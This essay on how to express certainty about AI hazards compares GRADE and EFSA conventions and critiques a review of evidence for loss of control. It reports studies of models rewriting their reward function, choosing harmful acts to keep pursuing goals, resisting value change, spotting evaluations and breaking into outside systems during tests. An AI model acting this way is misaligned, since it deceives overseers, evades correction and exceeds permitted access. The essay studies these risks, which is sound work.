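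The second trial added a group that saw no label. For about half the participants, it also left out the icons that illustrated the percentages, but this made no detectable difference to their answers. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | "Low" quality | No label | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
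| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Compared with no label, labelling evidence "low" quality reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19. Neither the differences between no label and "high" nor any of the differences in intention were statistically significant. Schneider and colleagues conclude that, without a label, people respond as if the evidence were of high quality. That is slightly too strong, because the unlabelled group's trust was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". They also suggest that readers may instead assume average quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

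An official who doesn't mention that the evidence is weak will probably gain some undeserved trust. That may tempt officials who want people to follow their advice, but Schneider and colleagues warn that leaving out this information may be unethical.

The lower ratings of effectiveness are harder to judge, because it is sensible to rely less on a poorly supported estimate. But if people judge hazards the same way, they will think a danger is smaller because it has been poorly studied. Both trials were about a protective measure, so neither tested this.

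### Two sentences about AI

When reading about AI hazards, people are especially likely to take low certainty to mean no effect or low risk, to mistake how certain experts are for how often harm occurs, or to assume that the evidence is good because nobody has said otherwise.

The laboratory trial of AI help for novices shows how the first can arise. Its best estimate was a slightly lower success rate with AI, and the evidence about mid-2025 models had low certainty. GRADE's standard wording would therefore be roughly:

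> AI models from mid-2025 may make little or no difference to novices' success in the laboratory.

Someone who reads quickly could conclude that the models are harmless. If a journalist shortens the sentence to "AI makes little difference to novices", the only sign of weak evidence disappears, and readers may then trust the claim more than they should. A better version is:

> A trial with 153 novices was too small to show whether AI models from mid-2025 help in the laboratory. The models could have more than doubled the novices' chance of success, or cut it to a quarter.

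The main point of the first sentence is that the evidence is weak, so this is harder to lose when someone shortens the text. The second sentence gives the confidence interval in words and rules out the reading that the trial found no danger.

The other example is an invented forecast:

> There is a 5–10% probability of serious data loss from AI agents at companies next year.

Readers could think that 5–10% of companies will lose data. Suppose the experts actually meant a 5–10% probability that more than 1 in 1,000 companies will. The misreading would then exaggerate that threshold by a factor of 50 to 100. The sentence also gives no hint of the evidence behind it, so some readers will assume that it is good. EFSA's rules suggest something closer to this:

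> The experts are 90–95% certain that AI agents will cause serious data loss at no more than 1 in 1,000 of the companies that use them next year. They see a 5–10% chance that the share will be higher. Both probabilities are judgements based on incident reports, which probably miss some cases.

In the focus groups, a statement that exposure was probably within the safe level left people's view of the risk largely unchanged. A statement about the smaller chance of exceeding that level made some people reconsider. No group had a majority in favour of combining the two statements, and EFSA's entry-level rule would allow a communicator to give only the first. But when the less probable outcome is very harmful, decision-makers need to see its probability, even if they would prefer a shorter text.

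Nobody has tested these rewritten sentences. Both are longer than the originals and contain more numbers. In the trials by Holst and colleagues, an extra number undid much of the benefit of plain language. An organisation that publishes AI risk assessments could run a similar trial on its own wording, with a few hundred readers for each version, and ask readers what the experts said before asking whether they liked the wording.

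## What have such methods shown when applied to AI hazards?

The evidence that people could lose control of AI systems is weak, but most of it points towards the hazard. This is the main finding of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues describe as the first structured assessment of the quality of this evidence. For comparison, one other project estimates probabilities of harm from AI, and another applies GRADE to machine-learning research on a different subject.

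Uuk and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They focus on systems that seek power and resist correction though nobody intended them to. They leave out a slower loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can take them back.

### From scores to labels

The reviewers took eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control might happen:

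- *Agency*: planning, using tools and pursuing goals without supervision
- *Autonomous replication*: making and maintaining copies of itself without help
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use
- *Persuasion*: changing people's minds
- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in the measure by which developers reward it
- *Self-preservation*: resisting being shut down
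- *Situational awareness*: knowing what it is and what situation it is in, such as a test, and acting on that knowledge
- *Strategic deception*: creating false beliefs in order to get some result

They then chose 19 studies, giving priority to influential ones and to those that dealt directly with a property. Some studies cover several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to rate. Three of the reviewers scored each combination on three kinds of validity, and the majority score counted:

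- *Construct validity* is whether the study measures the property and not something else, such as memory of the test questions.
- *Content validity* is whether it covers all the important parts of the property.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score is "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Fixed rules turn the three scores into a label for the study:

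1. If any score is insufficient, the study is speculative.
2. If at least two scores are reasonable and none is insufficient, the property is highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study found evidence against it.
3. Otherwise the property is weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property gets a "highly" label overall if at least one study supports that label and no study points the other way, even weakly. It gets a "weakly" label if the evidence points mainly in one direction. It is labeled speculative if all the studies are speculative or opposing studies roughly balance.

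This method takes its three kinds of validity from a framework for AI measurement by Salaudeen and colleagues, not from GRADE, and Uuk and colleagues added the scores and rules. It resembles GRADE in that raters look for listed weaknesses and report how good the evidence is without giving a probability. External validity covers much of what GRADE calls indirectness. But the raters do not check for imprecision, so a wide confidence interval does not lower a study's score. They also score studies one at a time and then count them, whereas GRADE users rate all the evidence on an outcome together.

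### Most properties are "weakly plausible"

The table counts every study, including the speculative ones. The strict and lenient columns contain the reviewers' own estimates of the labels harsher or more generous raters would give.

| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Strict | Published label | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
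| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
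| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The weaknesses differ from one property to another. In one reward-hacking study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against cheating did not eliminate this behaviour. However, it occurred less than 1% of the time, and developers may never train a model on such a series of tasks.

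Researchers tested 16 models for self-preservation in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way for the model to pursue its goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been trying to preserve itself, or might have been solving the problem it was given. In a second study, a model behaved differently when given explicit information that training would change its values, but the effect was much smaller without that information.

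Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays at "weakly plausible" under strict scoring. Situational awareness is the only property whose direction changes. The best study of it found that models failed tests designed to separate awareness from memory. The studies in favour could not rule out that models had memorised the answers or learned stock replies.

The lenient label of "highly plausible" for strategic deception seems to break the published rules. A property can't get that label if any study points the other way, and one study found that leading models mostly failed at deceptive, stealthy behaviour. More generous scoring would raise that study's validity, but its result would still count against strategic deception, so the label should stay at "weakly plausible" however lenient the raters are.

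### Did the raters agree?

The appendix lists all 75 scores from each rater. All three agreed on 45 (60%), and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24. The reviewers also report another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.67.

The two figures differ because raters chose "caution" 79% of the time. Any two raters agreed on about 73% of scores. The agreement expected by chance is 64% under kappa, because "caution" was so common, but only 18% under AC1. Uuk and colleagues prefer AC1, which was designed for lopsided ratings like these.

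The individual scores are more worrying than AC1 suggests. Of the 45 unanimous scores, 43 were "caution". At least one rater chose something other than "caution" in 32 cases, and all three agreed in only two of those. The raters therefore agreed that most of the evidence called for caution, but seldom agreed on which studies were better or worse than that. They were also not fully independent, because they could see a list of possible weaknesses that AI models had drawn up for each study.

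The labels for whole properties are more stable. Applying the rules to each rater's scores separately clearly changes only one label, because persuasion becomes "speculative" under the third rater's scores. But the labels are stable partly because the rules are coarse. The second rater's scores would make one deception study highly plausible, and the third rater's would make a different one highly plausible, yet in both cases the single contrary study keeps the property at "weakly plausible". A regulator can have some confidence in the labels, but much less in using the review to decide which experiments to rely on.

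### Do the rules treat evidence sensibly?

A study with two reasonable scores and one insufficient score is rated speculative, so it ranks below a study that needs caution in all three respects. A GRADE rater, by contrast, could deduct two levels from a randomised trial for one very serious flaw and still count it towards the result as low-certainty evidence. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can discard information, because a study with a positive result in an artificial setting may get the same label as one that found nothing. They advise readers to look at the direction of speculative studies' findings too.

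One study that lost its influence this way found that models can often detect when researchers are evaluating them. All three raters scored its construct validity as insufficient because the models might have memorised public tests. This objection is fair if the question is whether models understand their own situation, but it matters less if the worry is that they behave better under test, since a model could recognise a test from memory and change its behaviour.

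Treating opposing weak studies as cancelling out causes a different problem. One of the two replication studies reported that AI systems could copy themselves, and the other found that models fell short on the separate skills they would need. The reviewers applied the label "speculative". However, the reviewers' claims also cover near-future models, for which the two results are not equally informative. Newer models can probably do whatever older ones could, and they may succeed where older ones failed. The positive study therefore deserves more weight, provided its test was sound.

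The rules also leave room for judgement where they appear mechanical. Situational awareness has two weakly plausible studies and two weakly implausible ones, which, read literally, would make it speculative. The reviewers instead let a strong contrary study, rated "highly implausible", decide. That rating rested on two-to-one votes on both construct and content validity, so one changed vote on either would have reduced it to "weakly implausible".

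Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", although they decline to combine the eight labels. They say the phrase describes the evidence across the properties, none of which has a stronger positive label. GRADE's rule for models would give a different answer, because under it the weakest important input limits the result. If loss of control required all eight properties, the weak evidence on replication and the evidence against situational awareness would limit the conclusion. But a system might escape control without copying itself, so neither the best label nor the worst reliably summarizes the evidence, and the separate labels are more useful.

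#### Evidence that researchers may never get

No study received a reasonable score for external validity. Uuk and colleagues warn that such a score may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, however good the research, because no responsible researcher would create the conditions needed to observe them fully.

A study can still earn a "highly plausible" label under their rules if it has reasonable construct and content validity. Seven of the 25 combinations had reasonable construct validity, but only one had reasonable content validity. Researchers could therefore raise some labels by testing more parts of a property, even if the settings remained artificial. For example, they could test quiet ways of avoiding shutdown as well as reactions to a sudden threat.

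The reviewers also argue that regulators should not expect the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. This is sensible advice about when to act, but raising the rating itself would be a mistake, because weak evidence is still weak even if nobody could have obtained better.

The selection of studies adds some uncertainty. Influential papers tend to report striking results, so the sample probably contains too many positive findings. Uuk and colleagues reply that even this favourable sample supported nothing stronger than "weakly plausible". This is a good answer to concerns about exaggeration, but it does not show that the sample has the right balance of studies for and against each property.

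### Incidents involving real outside systems

The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. These incidents are more direct evidence than anything in the review because the systems and their owners were real.

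The incidents weaken one objection to staged experiments, that models go too far only when the target is invented. They do not establish how models behave in ordinary use, since they happened during tests of hacking ability. They are also better evidence of what models can do than of what models seek. A model that exceeds its limits while working on an assigned task has escaped its developers' control for a time, but has not necessarily tried to gain power or resist correction.

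Uuk and colleagues describe other researchers' scale, which has three degrees of loss of control: minor deviations, severe events that people can still stop, and severe events that they cannot. The 2026 incidents are evidence about the lower end of this scale. Using them to estimate the probability of the third degree would require assuming how often small failures grow into large ones.

The review's rules would handle such incidents badly. They score external validity as insufficient when the evidence comes from a single model in a single scenario, so a well-documented break-in could be labelled speculative while a staged experiment with 16 models was rated weakly plausible. That ranking makes sense for judging how often models do this, because one case gives no rate, but one confirmed case is enough to show that a model can do it outside a simulation. An updated review should rate claims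 about frequency and capability separately.

### Probability bands for AI risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead ask for the probability of harm. Their method comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how likely a chain of failures is to end in an accident. It divides a scenario into steps and gives each a conditional probability, as Murray and colleagues do in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

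Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that lead from the system to a harm. The scenarios cover harms from a system doing something dangerous well and from one failing at something useful. Assessors then choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood levels within a stated period. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

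Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood levels differ by orders of magnitude, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the highest level to anything rarer than 1 in a trillion at the lowest. EFSA's scale has six ranges above 10% but only one below 1%, because it was designed for ordinary scientific conclusions. That lowest range, "almost impossible (0–1%)", includes both a 1-in-200 catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million one, which Wisakanto and colleagues' levels can distinguish. A government might respond to those two risks very differently.

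Assessors may not be able to tell the lower bands apart. If they know each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which is too much to place it within a single order of magnitude. They record their evidence, assumptions and doubts in a log, and readers need that log as well as the risk level to find out how much the level rests on test data and how much on judgement.

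The method also has the team use the highest reasonable estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, to avoid understating the risk. Benford and colleagues object to the same mixture of belief and caution in food safety. A team could meet the objection by publishing its range of estimates beside the highest one.

The summary for each group of capabilities or effects shows only its highest-rated scenario, which can make the total risk look too small. In a hypothetical group of ten independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a 1% probability, the probability of at least one harm would be almost 10%, but the summary would show the level for 1%. The full matrix of scenarios would show all ten.

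When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, the spreadsheet for applying it was an early version in initial user testing. Their work is therefore a proposal for producing probabilities, not yet evidence that those probabilities are accurate.

### GRADE applied to machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers have begun to use GRADE as well. In the November 2026 review *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Quy and colleagues adapted GRADE's five reasons for lowering a certainty rating and applied them to 2,289 studies of routing. Routing is how an AI system decides which component, model or agent should handle a task. The review covers efficiency and performance, not hazards. The reviewers rated every comparison between methods as low or very low certainty.

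The main reason was that each team chose its own method for comparison. If one paper tests a new method against an old one and another paper uses a stronger comparison, their results cannot show which new method is better. Of the 2,184 studies with an empirical comparison, 38% had a high risk of bias and only 25% reported repeated runs or a measure of statistical uncertainty. Among the studies built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the models had seen the test questions during training. Researchers studying AI hazards have the same difficulty when they cannot tell whether a model is reasoning about its situation or remembering a test.

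The reviewers did rate some findings higher than others. Within one branch of the field, claims of better quality were more common for methods that blend the work of several components than for the standard method, with odds 2.9 times as high. This result held up in every check the reviewers tried, and they rated it low. Across 20 families of methods, claims of saving computing were less common where claims of better quality were more common. The correlation was −0.54, but it shrank to −0.13 when the reviewers counted only papers from named journals and conferences, and they rated this finding very low.

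Mai and colleagues are inconsistent about where the ratings start. They say in their methods section that comparisons between methods start at low certainty because the evidence is observational, but in the caption of their results table they say that ratings start at high and lose a level for each serious concern. The blending result had at least two concerns, bias and indirect comparisons, yet ended at low. That fits a start at high, since two deductions from low would have put it at the bottom of the scale.

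For AI hazards, the starting level should depend on where the comparison comes from. Randomised uplift trials and well-controlled staged experiments can start at high. But a comparison of deception rates for two companies' models should start at low if the rates come from separate papers with different scenarios, even if each experiment was well controlled.

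## What does the same AI claim look like under each convention?

Two claims about AI show where each convention works and where it fails. The first is that an AI system released by the end of 2027 will at least double novices' success at a laboratory task, an effect whose size researchers could measure in a trial. The second is that people will permanently lose control of an AI system by the end of 2035, a single event that has never happened. The trial and survey results used below are real, but the ratings, probability ranges and thresholds are illustrative.

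### Does AI double novices' success?

Both conventions need a more precise question. "An AI system" could mean the best one or any of the dozens on sale, and a doubling is more likely if any of them will do. A panel could choose the core sequence of three tasks from the 2025 laboratory trial and ask:

> Suppose researchers repeat the 2025 trial in early 2028 with a very large number of novices and the most capable AI system on public sale at the end of 2027. Will novices with that system complete the core sequence at least twice as often as novices with only the internet?

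The panel would also have to say how to identify the most capable system, for instance by its score on a named biology test. As in 2025, the models would run without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

A GRADE-style evidence profile might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | One randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025 |
| Success with the internet alone | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
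| Success with AI as well | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Ratio | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Risk of bias | No deduction |
| Inconsistency | No deduction, because there is only one trial |
| Indirectness | One level, because the models are more than two years older |
| Imprecision | Two levels, because the interval includes both a doubling and a large fall |
| Publication bias | No deduction, though developers may have unpublished trials |
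| Certainty that AI does not double success | Very low |

The last row is about the opposite of the original claim because the best estimate, 0.79, is below 2. The profile also leaves out the experiment in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks. Accuracy on those tasks is a different outcome, so it would need its own row, and GRADE has no method for calculating how much that result should change the answer about laboratory work.

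An EFSA panel would list whatever could move its answer, including the computer tasks:

| Evidence or uncertainty | Effect on the probability of a doubling |
|---|---|
| Only nine people completed the sequence in 2025 | Either way |
| Newer models avoid mistakes that the 2025 models made | Higher |
| AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on computer tasks | Higher |
| Forecasters who knew the trial's result expected 11% to succeed with AI in 2030, and a doubling requires about 13% | Lower |
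| Novices with only the internet may do better by 2028 | Lower |

A rough calculation can help the panel choose a range. If the panel treats the trial's interval as a distribution for the true ratio, mid-2025 models have a 6% probability of at least doubling success. Late-2027 models may differ in ways that cannot be learned from the trial, so the panel might double the spread of the distribution (on a logarithmic scale), which raises the probability to 22%. If the panel also moves the middle of the distribution from 0.79 to 1.5, because newer models probably help more, the probability is 41%.

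In the step from 6% to 22%, the evidence weakened and the hazard became more probable. But more uncertainty can also make harm less probable. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use an example about unfair hiring to show that this happens when the best estimate is already on the harmful side of a threshold. So a reader cannot tell from a GRADE downgrade whether the probability should go up or down.

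The panel's statement might be:

> The probability of at least a doubling is 10–66%. We excluded lower values because newer models avoid some of the 2025 models' mistakes and AI already helped novices greatly on computer tasks. We excluded higher values because the trial found no clear benefit and informed forecasters expected little. We could not judge how novices' everyday experience with AI will affect their skill by 2028, and assumed it will have no effect.

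This answers the original question, but the range is wide, and readers cannot tell how much weight the panel gave to the computer tasks. A panel that trusted those tasks less might report 5–33%.

### Will people lose control of an AI system?

Nobody could confirm that a loss of control was permanent, because people might always regain control later. A panel that wants a checkable question has to use a substitute:

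> By the end of 2035, will an AI system have caused at least $1 billion of damage and kept running for a year after its developer and a government began trying to shut it down?

The damage threshold excludes a harmless program that nobody manages to remove. The panel must also exclude copies that people choose to run. Anyone can keep running a downloaded model against its developer's wishes, but that person has not lost control of it.

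The choice of event can change the probability enormously. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system may be tiny, while the chance of harm from at least one interaction within a year is much higher. For example, if each use had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a loss of control, a billion independent uses would have a 63% chance of starting at least one.

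GRADE's form is mostly empty for this claim:

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone whom AI systems could affect until 2035 |
| Intervention | AI systems in use until 2035, many of which do not exist yet |
| Comparison | None, since the event could not happen without AI |
| Studies that observed the outcome | None |
| Effect estimate | None |
| Certainty | Nothing to rate |

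GRADE raters could work without a comparison, as in the colonoscopy study, but they would still need cases to count, so the lack of cases is the larger problem. A panel could instead rate narrower claims, such as that models deceive their operators, much as Uuk and colleagues labelled eight properties of AI systems. But those ratings would not give the probability of the event.

EFSA's format has room for the claim. The main uncertainties are:

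- how capable AI systems will be by 2035 and what access companies will give them;
- whether deception and rule-breaking in tests carry over to ordinary use;
- how often small failures grow into large ones;
- how well developers and governments would respond.

Two panels could follow the same instructions and report very different ranges. One excludes only the values it can rule out with evidence. It excludes everything above 90%, because no known AI system has yet stayed out of control for long, but finds no evidence against the lowest values, so it reports 0–90%. The other panel reports 1–10%, based on chained estimates like Carlsmith's six steps and on its members' own views. The first panel is honest about the evidence, but its range hardly narrows the answer. The second range is more useful if it is right, but it depends almost entirely on judgement.

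Either panel might be unable to judge whether governments will halt the development of more capable systems, and so assume that they won't. Its probability would then apply only if that assumption held. Benford and colleagues cite a 2008 case in which EFSA reported that exposure to melamine exceeded the tolerable intake in one scenario, but that it was unknown whether the scenario might occur in Europe. They advise panels in this position to consider whether a conditional answer is worth giving or whether to report the assessment as inconclusive.

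### How the two formats compare

| Criterion | GRADE-style profile | EFSA-style statement |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing direction | Raters have to add a note | Experts shift the range |
| Using indirect evidence | Deductions are visible, but different outcomes stay in separate rows | Experts combine everything, but readers may not see the weights |
| Admitting ignorance | "Very low" covers evidence that is weak in very different ways | Experts can report "inconclusive", if they are willing to |
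| Being checked later | Nobody can score a single rating | Possible for the first claim, barely for the second |
| Resisting false precision | Good, unless someone quotes the estimate alone | Depends on how wide a range the experts give |
| Resisting developers' influence | A fixed checklist helps, but untested hazards look unproven | Missing tests widen the range, but the choice of event can be misleading |
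| Serving a decision with a threshold | Poor | Good if the whole range is on one side |

Checking even the first claim would take a large trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. That would show that AI helps, but showing that the ratio is above 2 would take an even larger trial.

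For the second claim, publishing a probability could change the outcome. *Out of sight but still in mind* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2024) gives the example of a central bank that publishes a high probability of a credit crunch. Regulators might then prevent the crunch, or frightened customers might cause it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, if a panel gave a high probability of losing control of AI, governments responded with strict rules, and no disaster followed, that would not show that the panel had been wrong.

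Developers' influence matters as a criterion because developers produce much of the evidence. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and lets companies argue that their system poses no significant risk even if its use is on the high-risk list. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of probability suits it. A company that counts only observed harms can estimate the probability as zero if it has observed none, which gives it a reason to collect less data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations.

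That zero would be unacceptable under either convention, but missing tests have different consequences under each. If a developer tests little, GRADE raters would rate the certainty of harm as very low, which the developer can present as a lack of proof. EFSA's experts would give a wide range, and if the regulator acts on the upper end, the developer has a reason to run more tests. This works only if an independent panel chooses the question and the range. EFSA has experts declare their interests and excludes those with a conflict from the discussion. An AI panel would need a similar rule, which would be hard to apply where many of the experts have worked for a developer.

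A regulator that requires extra safeguards whenever the probability of a doubling exceeds 5% can tell from the illustrative 10–66% range that they are required. If the threshold is 50%, the regulator can't tell, because the range includes values on both sides of it. The GRADE rating isn't enough to decide either case.

### Strength of knowledge

In the risk-science framework that Derbyshire and Aven describe, an assessment states the possible consequences, a measure of uncertainty such as a probability, and the knowledge behind both. Assessors then judge how strong that knowledge is, because a probability alone may show little about the evidence behind it. Without this judgement, people may dismiss a disaster because its probability is low, even when little evidence supports that figure.

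Britain's response to covid-19 shows the danger. In February 2020, the government decided against an immediate strict quarantine. According to Derbyshire and Aven, an estimate partly based on Chinese data influenced that decision by predicting how many hospital patients would need intensive care. Later data from Italy suggested that the estimate was too low. A GRADE rater would have called the Chinese data indirect, and a warning beside the estimate might have led to more caution.

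Wilson and colleagues, who want AI researchers to adopt this practice, describe a scale of strong, moderate and weak knowledge. Weak knowledge doesn't imply a poor assessment, since a careful team with few data may produce a better one than a team with more data that hides its assumptions. They also found that three-quarters of the results in their review of AI fairness tests for hiring had no estimate of variability. A panel that relied on such results would often have to guess how far to trust them.

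Derbyshire and Aven would have an assessment also cover what the assessors do not know and how knowledge and ignorance may change over time. They mention AI as a field where each advance may lead to more new questions than answers.

### Publishing the profile beside the probability

A combined format could include all of this. The table shows shortened entries for the two claims, using the more cautious panel's range for the second.

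| Part | Doubling of novices' success | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence profile | One trial, very low certainty; later models probably help more | No cases; separate ratings for narrower claims, such as deception |
| Probability | 10–66% | 0–90% |
| Assumption about what stays unquantified | Everyday experience with AI has no effect | Governments do not halt development |
| Missing evidence | A larger trial; developers' unpublished results | Tests of future systems; unreported incidents |
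| Review when | A new model does much better on standard biology tests | A system resists shutdown outside a test |

Putting a certainty rating beside a probability range could recreate the problem with the IPCC's two scales. A reader who sees "very low certainty" beside 10–66% might widen the range further.

The format can avoid part of this problem with a fixed rule that experts account for the weaknesses in the profile when they choose the range, so readers should not adjust for them again. The IPCC's guidance has no such rule. Under this rule, the certainty rating applies to the trial evidence, not the probability.

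A strength-of-knowledge label is harder to defend, because it applies to the probability itself. If a panel has already widened its range because the evidence is weak and then adds "weak knowledge", readers may count the same weakness twice. The label is more useful beside a single figure such as 50%, which could be based on a thousand observations or on none. With a range, the panel could instead say what evidence would change it. A large trial could move the first claim's range below 10% or above 90%. No feasible study would narrow the second claim's range much, and the panel should say so.

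Readers might still mix the two judgements, as the climate experts did in the study by Kause and colleagues, and nobody has tested the combined format on readers. The format also takes more work than either of its parts, so a panel might use it only for claims that could change a decision.

### Should experts give a probability at all?

Some researchers would object to giving the second claim any probability. Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about which scenarios are possible as well as how probable they are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, contrast AI with nuclear power. A 1975 study of American reactors could break an accident into failures of known parts and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot even conceive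 of all the relevant events.

A number may also do harm, because an official who reads "1–10%" could treat it as a measurement and plan only for the 90% or more of cases in which nothing happens. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* warns against dismissing extreme outcomes in this way. It argues that in many cases knowledge about them is inevitably weak, because they would come from effects nobody has yet identified.

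EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* partly supports the critics. It explains that if experts cannot quantify a source of uncertainty at all, that source could change the answer by any amount in either direction, so they may be unable to draw any conclusion.

Benford and colleagues nevertheless hold that people can give a probability for anything they could in principle bet on. They could bet on the score of a match but not on whether it will be a "good game", because they might disagree about who had won the bet. The question about $1 billion of damage passes this test, but that does not mean anyone can predict the answer well.

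A better reply to the critics is that decisions imply a probability even when no one states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. A government that weighs only expected costs should pay for it if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If it refuses, it is acting as if the probability were lower.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because the refusal implies only that the probability is below 0.1%. It doesn't imply even that if the government doubted that the safeguard would work or objected to it for other reasons. A government can also act on severity without first asking how probable the harm is. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act does this when it bans some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions). However, a government cannot use severity alone to decide which AI systems to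 restrict for fear of losing control of them, because it could imagine a catastrophe from almost any advanced system.

If the government's threshold is 0.1%, experts therefore need only say whether they judge the probability to be above or below it, rather than estimate it. The panel that reported 1–10% would say it is above, but the panel that reported 0–90% could not say. In that case, the government would have to decide based on the severity of the harm, the cost of the safeguard and how easily it could reverse the decision.
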